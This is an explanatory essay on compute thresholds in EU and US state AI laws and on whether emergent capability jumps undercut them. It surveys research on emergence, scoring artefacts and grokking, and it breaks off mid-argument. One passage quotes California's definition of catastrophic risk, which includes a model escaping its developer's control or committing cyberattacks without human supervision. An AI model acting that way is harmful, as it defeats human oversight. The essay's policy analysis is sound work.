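# Do Unpredictable Capability Jumps Undercut Training-Compute Thresholds in AI Law?

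## Training-compute thresholds and the laws that use them

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation set by law. Developers who use more than that amount to train an AI model take on duties, such as safety testing or incident reporting, that developers of smaller models do not have. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with such thresholds. Supporters and critics of the thresholds both start from the claim that nobody can reliably predict what the next, larger model will be able to do. Supporters infer that governments should watch the largest models, while critics infer that the size of a training run is a poor guide to danger and therefore a poor basis for a legal threshold.

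These laws mostly require developers above the threshold to disclose information to a regulator or the public, and to have a process for finding and handling serious risks. None of them caps the size of a training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends a similar role for compute, as an initial filter. This is an easy first test that selects models for closer examination but doesn't determine what safeguards they need.

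### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. It is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations in the training run.

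That total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

For most language models there is a simple way to estimate the total without looking at the chips at all:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running a token forward through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula fits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, plugging in the full parameter count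 would overstate the training compute.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the three American states. A model of that size crosses the EU threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and would need about 41 trillion to cross the American one. The run used about as much compute as 200,000 A100s can deliver in a week at full speed.

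The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include both methods. In the hardware method, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that peak actually reached, since real chips never quite work at full speed. The Commission accepts any method, provided the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would still leave Llama 3.1 405B well over the EU threshold, at 2.7 × 10^25, but it could decide whether a model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold. Checking a developer's figure from outside is harder. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, covers the problems of unusual architectures and training runs that developers never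 declare.

### What crossing the line does

The table gives the position in December 2026, with the revoked federal order for comparison.

| Law | Line (total operations) | Legal effect | Revenue test | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption of "high-impact capabilities" | None | Counted |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Duty to report to the federal government | None | Not specified |
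| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Definition of "frontier model" | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Counted |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Definition of "frontier model" | Same | Counted |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Definition of "frontier model" | Same | Counted |

The European rule is the most indirect of these. The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute serves only as evidence for the first condition, and the law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. This account follows the Commission's consolidated text, current to 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments. They did not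 change the threshold.

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission interprets this as a relative standard and expects it to rise as models improve, but the Act's compute threshold is a fixed number. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2024 and be far behind them now, yet the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities would still apply until its provider showed otherwise.

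Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the same notification that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the provider. Providers cannot rely on safeguards to make this argument, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk and not as evidence that there is none. The provider's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

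The Commission will accept benchmark scores that a provider has forecast, for example from scaling analyses, as evidence about a model it has not finished training. That only makes sense if developers can predict at least some capabilities in advance. Yet the legislators also wrote in *Recital 111* of the Act that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. The two positions are compatible, since benchmark scores could be forecastable while other abilities are not.

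A provider whose model stays in the class must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, these duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have two more years to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission's power to enforce the duties, including through fines, began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

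Europe also has a second, lower compute threshold, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Under European Commission guidelines, which are not binding law, a model generally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Exceptions depend on the facts about the model. For example, the Commission says that a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. Providers of models that qualify have documentation and copyright duties, but they have systemic-risk duties only if the model also meets Article 51.

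### The American lines

The first American training-compute threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Secretary of Commerce could replace with other technical conditions. The threshold was much lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, probably because a model built for biology could be dangerous in that field at a small fraction of the scale. Crossing either threshold triggered reporting requirements. According to Heim and Koessler, companies had to notify the government of training they were doing or planning, report how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No federal threshold of this kind has replaced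 it, but states have adopted the 10^26 figure.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that used more than 10^26 operations in training, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains one. Because this is a definition rather than a presumption, developers cannot rebut it. The law bases two tiers of duties on the definition. The text cited here is the version signed in September 2025, from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

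Every frontier developer, whatever its income, must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision; or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

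The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. California therefore uses capability thresholds, meaning levels of measured ability at which duties apply, but each company sets its own, and only companies that already exceed the compute and revenue thresholds have to set them.

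Oddly, the revenue test measures income rather than resources. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model with far more than 10^26 operations, and have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed the threshold. A rich company whose largest model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the statute.

New York adopted nearly the same scheme as California. The governor signed the original bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the first version and substitutes definitions that match California's almost word for word, including the 10^26 compute threshold and the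 $500 million test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide for the insurance trade.

New York's law differs from California's in the duties it imposes. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's running costs. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

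Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its main duties start only in 2028. The enacted law keeps the 10^26 definition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first law in the United States to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed text, starts both the audits and the safety frameworks in January 2028, bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company, and includes the 72-hour deadline for incidents.

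### Which operations count

A model's training-compute total depends on which stages of training are counted. The first stage, traditionally the largest, is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now go on to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, and to apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behavior that scored well.

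All three state definitions add these later stages to the total, along with any other material modification the developer makes, and so does the EU. Recital 111 in the European Commission's text lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as parts of the cumulative count, and the Commission has set out the details at much greater length than any American state. Its general rule counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If it merges two existing models, the training compute of both counts.

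The exclusions are at least as important. A provider may leave out:

- compute spent on evaluations and red-teaming
- compute spent on research that improves the model only by teaching the researchers something
- compute used to train separate reward models, which score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning
- compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access
- compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one

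The last item can make a model's compute count understate its capability, because a small model can acquire much of what a very large one learned while the compute used to train the large one is left out of the small one's total. The state definitions do not mention distillation or synthetic data by name, so how they apply to either is a matter of interpretation.

Heim and Koessler think regulators should count only pre-training compute. They point out that the evidence linking compute to performance comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to its size, data or compute. Those formulas describe pre-training. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to total training compute, and added 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. It is also hard to measure, because many companies may fine-tune the same model many times.

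This was a reasonable view of training in 2024, but the second reason depends on developers using little compute in the later stages. If a company used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the EU and state rules would count twice as much as Heim and Koessler's rule. Their paper also reports that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which is a problem for both approaches. If a step uses 1% of the run's compute but has the same effect as multiplying the run by five, including it barely changes the regulator's total.

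The European Commission treats someone who modifies another company's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B this would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. California and New York seem to reach a similar result because their definitions of a frontier developer cover only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On the plain wording, a small firm that fine-tunes another company's very large model does not become a frontier developer by doing so.

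The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training begins, because runs of this size require booking hardware in advance. If the estimate falls short of 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has to keep counting, even after release. The Commission regards later versions built on the same pre-training run by the same provider as one model, so a model can cross the threshold years after its release.

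### Moving the line, or going around it

Under Article 52, the European Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Recital 111 adds the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can operate and its number of users, so a modest model with a very large number of users could qualify. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

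The Commission can also change the threshold itself by a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under powers the legislators have granted it. Article 51 in the European Commission's text requires it to do so when necessary to keep the thresholds in step with the state of the art, and also lets it add benchmarks to the compute test. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. There are reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But it may also need to rise, because cheaper computing brings smaller companies over a fixed threshold and experience may show that models just above it are fairly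 harmless.

The state definitions have no equivalent of designation. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under these definitions, however capable it turns out to be. In the findings in AGORA's copy of the law, California's legislators concede that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be needed. New York's office must include any recommended changes to the law in an annual report starting in 2028. The engrossed Illinois bill provides for a similar report starting in 2029.

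California's reviews start sooner. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider factors including how simple a definition is to apply, whether a developer can know before training begins that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify whether it is covered. A threshold based on the number of training operations does well on all three. A capability test does worse on the second, because a model can't be tested before it is trained.

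## What "emergence" and "capability jump" can mean

Supporters and critics of compute thresholds both say that capabilities are unpredictable, and "emergence" is the usual word for this. Researchers use the word for several different things. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, counted at least four uses, two of which are near opposites: a property that nobody trained the model to have, and a property that the model learned from its training data. What a surprise implies for a law based on compute depends on the kind of surprise, so it helps to separate five senses:

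- An undesigned capability is one that nobody deliberately built into a model.
- A jump along compute is a sharp rise in a capability as training compute grows while training methods stay the same.
- An unforecast capability is one that nobody predicted, whether it arrived suddenly or gradually.
- A jump made by the measure is a sharp rise in a test score while the skill behind it improves smoothly.
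- A jump off compute is a sharp rise in a capability while training compute stays the same or falls.

One event can fit several of these meanings. A model's arithmetic score might rise sharply as compute grows, the rise might surprise its developers, and much of the steepness might come from how they graded the answers.

Programmers design almost none of what a language model does. They choose the network's structure and the training procedure, but the parameters start as random numbers, and nobody types in the fact that apples grow on trees. According to CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, a new model's specific abilities are "discovered, not designed". This applies equally to models trained with 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, so it can't by itself justify treating them differently.

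### From physics to language models

The idea of emergence comes partly from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that a scientist could start from those laws and reconstruct everything else. Anderson wrote that the behavior of a large collection of particles does not follow from a "simple extrapolation" of the properties of a few. For example, physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity, in which a material's electrical resistance disappears, 30 years before they explained it.

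Anderson was writing about extrapolation from the parts of a system to the whole. AI researchers usually extrapolate from small models to large ones, and even a small model is a whole system with millions or billions of parts. Either kind of extrapolation can fail when the other doesn't. Nobody can derive GPT-3's abilities from the arithmetic of a single parameter, but someone might still predict them from the test scores of smaller models in the same family.

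When researchers began applying the word "emergence" to language models, they disagreed about its meaning. A 2021 Stanford report by Bommasani and colleagues defined emergence as behavior that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", meaning that nobody designed it. Steinhardt replied in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) that this better described self-organizing systems, and proposed defining emergence as a qualitative change in behavior that comes from varying a quantity, such as ice melting as the temperature rises. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from greater scale, including gradual ones, and "phase transition" for the sharp ones.

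*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) adapted Steinhardt's definition and made it popular. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The paper plotted published test results for several families of models against training compute. On many tests, scores stayed near random guessing across several model sizes and then climbed well above it. In a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10^23.

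Their most striking case is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example to follow, GPT-3 did no better than chance, and neither did Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the problem, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM then did well without that change at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, although a smaller PaLM trained with about a tenth as much compute had not. Because both PaLM models belong to the same family, this looks like a real jump with increasing compute, and the people best placed to predict it did not.

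In their definition, Wei and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities are absent in smaller models and "thus" can't be predicted by extrapolating from those models, but an ability can have either property without the other. Whether extrapolation fails also depends on what the forecaster measured and how. Suppose three small models all score zero on a test, while the probability they give to the correct answer rises steadily from the smallest to the largest. A forecaster who recorded those probabilities might predict roughly when the ability will appear, even though all three models lack it. Extrapolation can also fail when small models have some of the ability. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later blog post, Wei pointed to tests on which scores fall as models grow and then shoot up, so extrapolating from the small models gives the wrong answer.

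CSET adds that the short definition leaves out suddenness as well, although Wei and colleagues clearly didn't mean to include abilities that arrive gradually. Whether the published jumps are sudden is also open to dispute, because each model family has only a few sizes. Rogers and Luccioni argue that models of intermediate size would probably fill in a smooth curve. Wei granted that this was reasonable in theory but replied that the rise still couldn't be predicted from the flat part of the curve. Wei noted that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviors couldn't be predicted even from models with half the compute. Rogers and Luccioni found the comparison unfair because OpenAI knew its target in advance and had optimized for predictability, whereas nobody had planned the other tests for forecasting. If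 they are right, some of the unpredictability comes from how little effort went into prediction.

In the list that Wei and colleagues compiled, abilities emerge at levels of training compute ranging from about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, for eight-digit addition by models trained to write out their working, to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for Word in Context. The highest level is about 28,000 times the lowest, and all of them are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A supporter of thresholds can reasonably cite this record as a reason to expect more jumps in larger models, but it gives no reason to draw the line at 10^25 or 10^26 in particular.

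The same ability can also appear at different amounts of training compute in different models. Wei and colleagues, whose paper did the most to popularize the idea that abilities jump as compute increases, found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model beat chance but larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models, trained with more compute, did not. They suggested that better data and differences in architecture may explain this.

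### How a measure can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, divided emergence into sharpness and unpredictability, and argued that a researcher's choice of score can produce both. Their argument starts from scaling laws, in which a model's average error per token, called its loss, falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration they assume

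loss = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The probability p of getting one token right is therefore

p = exp(−loss)

which climbs smoothly toward 1 as the model grows. Now suppose a test requires an answer of L tokens and gives credit only if all of them are right. If errors are independent of each other, the chance of a correct answer is

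accuracy ≈ p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not really independent, but the curves that come out of this formula look much like the published jumps. For an answer of 20 tokens, the formula gives:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all 20 are right (p^20) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

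Raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 percentage points to the score, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 70. The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as p rises, with no jump.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time would answer about one question in 1,250 correctly. On a test of 100 questions it would almost certainly score zero, and a researcher might conclude it couldn't do the task at all.

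Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. The usual marking gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. On a question with two options, a model scores zero if it gives the correct one a probability of 45% or 49%, but gets full marks at 51%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, scores on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, the models improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance.

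They next looked at BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the claimed jumps came. Models showed any sign of emergence on at most five of its 39 preferred measures. Two measures, exact match with the right answer and multiple-choice marking, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Because LaMDA's outputs were public, they could rescore the tasks on which it had shown jumps under multiple-choice marking. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which penalizes a model according to the squared distance between its stated probabilities and the truth.

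Finally, they created apparent jumps themselves. They took small image networks that improved steadily at reconstructing pictures and counted a picture as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff they had chosen. The networks then seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This is perhaps their most persuasive result, because nobody had reported sudden abilities in networks of this kind, and the cutoff alone made one appear.

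In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some earlier claims of emergence were probably mirages, but explicitly did not claim that large language models can't have emergent abilities. But according to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the paper had led to the earlier work being "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact matching could make gradual improvement look like emergence, though they thought this was an incomplete explanation.

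Later evidence supports them on that point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of partly trained models on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. The researchers scored the models by the Brier score and by the probability they gave to the correct answer, neither of which has a cutoff. Performance still improved abruptly once pretraining loss, the model's error at predicting text, fell below a certain level. The jump is tied to a level of loss, and it corresponds to a particular level of compute only while training methods stay the same. If a developer reached the same loss with less compute, the jump would occur at a lower level of compute.

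*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes another kind of discontinuity. The researchers trained models to do addition, varying the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting parameters, and tested them on problems of unfamiliar length. The results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so a small random difference could determine whether a model learned the skill. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems right, so each claimed jump needs its own check.

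### When only the whole answer counts

Another reply accepts the mathematics but holds that exact match is the right measure for many tasks. Wei wrote that someone who asks a model for 15 + 23 wants the answer 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use. On this view, a smooth curve on some other measure doesn't make the jump any less important. Rogers and Luccioni attribute a similar reply to Anderljung and colleagues, who argued in 2023 for regulating frontier models.

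The reply is especially strong for dangerous tasks. A cyberattack may need all 20 of its steps to work, so a model that gets 16 right may do no damage. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. If a model can cause harm only by completing the whole task, a regulator needs to know its chance of doing so.

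But not all harm works this way. An attacker who can see which attempts failed may try again. In the 20-token example, a model with a 12% chance of success per attempt has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A person with some expertise could also correct a few wrong steps, so a model that gets 18 out of 20 right might be very useful to them. The all-or-nothing score fits cases where a single error ruins the attempt and nobody can spot or repair it. When people can retry or make repairs, the danger grows earlier and more gradually than that score does.

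Even where the strict score is the right one, a smooth measure could provide a warning. A forecaster who knew how p grows with compute, and how many steps a task needs, could calculate when success will become likely. In the blog post, Wei agreed that this would be very significant but had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do it. CSET points out that researchers devised the smooth measures for arithmetic after they had seen the jumps. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to break into parts. CSET contrasts it with a RAND experiment that tested whether a language model's help improved plans for biological attacks. Teams spent hundreds of hours planning, some with a model and some without, and it's hard to say what part of that task would correspond to a single digit.

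The effect of small forecasting errors also grows with the length of the task. If a task has 100 steps, a 98% success rate on each step gives a 13% chance of completing the task, and a 99% rate gives 37%. A forecast that is off by one percentage point on each step could therefore be off by a factor of nearly three on the whole task.

### Changes inside the network

Some complexity scientists think that nearly all of this discussion misuses the word "emergence". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve it for a change in a system's internal organization that allows a simpler description of what the system does. In their standard example, an engineer can predict how water flows from properties such as its pressure and total mass, without following individual molecules. For a language model, they would want evidence that the network had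 formed a small set of internal variables that explain its success, so that researchers could ignore most of the detail in its parameters.

They regard this as Anderson's real point. In their view, a sudden improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program that lacks only its last control loop does nothing useful. Adding the loop makes its performance jump, but nobody would call the result emergent.

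Krakauer and colleagues consider language models an especially hard case. A crystal gets its structure from simple particles that follow simple rules, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually to fit an enormous body of human writing. Training may have built an impressive ability piece by piece from that data. They therefore argue that test scores alone can't show whether an ability is emergent, and that researchers have to look inside the network.

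One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to form an internal picture of the board without any increase in scale. They are cautious even about this example, since a later study suggested that the picture was many separate rules of thumb.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that the abilities of these networks are genuinely emergent because they arise from many simple units acting together and belong to no single unit. Havlík thinks arguments over measures and loss thresholds miss this. This standard is much easier to meet than Krakauer and colleagues' standard, and a network that recognizes cats would meet it.

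The dispute matters for the science of these systems, but it has little bearing on a compute threshold. A regulator can't determine from a count of arithmetic operations whether a network's internal structure has reorganized. A model that could plan a cyberattack by combining thousands of memorized tricks would also be just as dangerous as one that could do so using an internal theory of computer networks.

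### Cases that separate the senses

Showing that a capability jumps is not enough to show that it is unpredictable, because a sharp change can still be easy to forecast. Ice melts abruptly, but at a known temperature. Similarly, a forecaster who had measured p in several small models could predict a steep rise in the score on 20-token answers before anyone trained the large model.

A capability can also grow gradually and still surprise everyone, most simply because nobody tested for it. Rogers and Luccioni mention that ChatGPT can produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves. This doesn't surprise them, because the web contains so many chess games, but it might well surprise a developer who had never checked the training data for chess. The skill could have improved a little with every model without anyone forecasting it. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act states that people may understand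 a model better once it is on the market, which requires only this kind of ignorance and not a jump in capability.

Capabilities that developers did not design can also improve smoothly and predictably. With only a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 set records on two question-answering tests, TriviaQA and PIQA, beating models trained specifically for those tasks. Wei and colleagues say such abilities are not necessarily emergent, because they improve smoothly and predictably with scale.

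A phenomenon called grokking shows why it matters that the laws count compute and not parameters. In experiments that Steinhardt describes in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, small networks learned their training examples of simple logic and mathematics problems perfectly within 1,000 steps, but failed almost completely on new ones. After about 100,000 steps their scores on new problems suddenly rose, and by a million steps they were nearly perfect. Each step added to the training compute while the number of parameters stayed the same, so the jump would appear on a plot against compute but not on one against parameters.

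The senses differ in what they imply about compute:

| Sense | Example | What it implies about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Undesigned capability | GPT-3's answers to trivia questions | Very little, since nearly all abilities of models of every size are undesigned |
| Jump along compute | PaLM on Word in Context | Larger training runs deserve attention while methods stay the same, but the jump doesn't show where to put a threshold |
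| Unforecast capability | A skill that nobody thought to test | Models need testing after training; compute helps to choose which ones only if surprises are more common or more serious in large models |
| Jump made by the measure | GPT-3's exact answers in addition | The underlying skill may follow compute smoothly, which could allow a forecast, even if the harm depends on the strict score |
| Jump off compute | The smaller PaLM model's success on 14 tasks | A fixed compute threshold can miss the model that gains the capability |

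## The argument that unpredictable capabilities call for regulation by scale

Most arguments for compute thresholds start from a contrast that Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues drew in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) between a model's average performance and its specific abilities. A developer can predict quite well how much a larger training run will reduce a model's average error, but not which tasks the model will then be able to do. They compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. Companies can therefore more easily justify spending millions of dollars on a larger model, but they may release it without knowing everything it can do.

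Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, gave three examples of abrupt gains. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on the MMLU exam, where guessing would give 25%, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Roughly doubling the size of a Google model that writes computer programs raised its success rate from 6% to 13%, after very small gains at smaller sizes.

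They also tested an ability that nobody had tried to build, asking language models to predict from the records of Florida defendants who would reoffend. Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63%, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a tool built to score this risk. When the descriptions included race, the largest model's false-positive rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The researchers did not think anyone should use language models for this task, but chose it to show that a harmful ability can develop without anyone forecasting it.

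Ganguli and colleagues warned that large models might gain harmful abilities that smaller ones lack, but they did not propose a compute threshold. They recommended more computing power for academics, more red-teaming, better evaluation tools and research into why capabilities jump. In their experience, such jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) connected unpredictable capabilities to a training-compute threshold. Because nobody could reliably say which models would be dangerous, they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might be. They listed one simple rule as an option, without definitely recommending it, that would cover any broadly capable model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 FLOP.

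Later papers argue more directly from unpredictable capabilities to regulation by compute. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) writes that people often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its release, so governments use compute as a proxy instead. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that the ways advanced AI could fail may be fundamentally unpredictable. They want compute to be the trigger for regulation because tests for known dangers would miss unknown ones.

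Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities may arrive without anyone having forecast them.
2. They will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute.
3. Tests can reveal a model's capabilities only once training has produced something to test, but a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts.
4. Examining a model costs little compared with missing a dangerous one.

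The conclusion is that governments should require developers to examine models above a set amount of training compute.

### Knowing where without knowing what

Only the second premise gives a reason to single out large models. Without it, the others would support examining every new model, or a random sample of them. Because that premise is a prediction, the argument assumes that people don't know which capabilities will appear or when, but can be confident that they will appear first in large models.

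Someone can be confident that new capabilities will appear first in the largest models without being able to predict when, just as they can be sure that the highest village in a valley will get the first snow without knowing the date. But that confidence needs its own evidence, and a list of past surprises supports it only if the surprises happened mainly in the largest models.

Anderljung and colleagues, who support regulation by scale, point out that models trained with more compute have tended to have broader and deeper capabilities. They expect the most capable models to keep using vast amounts of compute even if scaling slows, because the best methods will be those that can use it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the developers who invest most in compute discover dangerous capabilities first, so their decisions deserve particular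 scrutiny. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article in Transformer, similarly claims that the leading language models had until then consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

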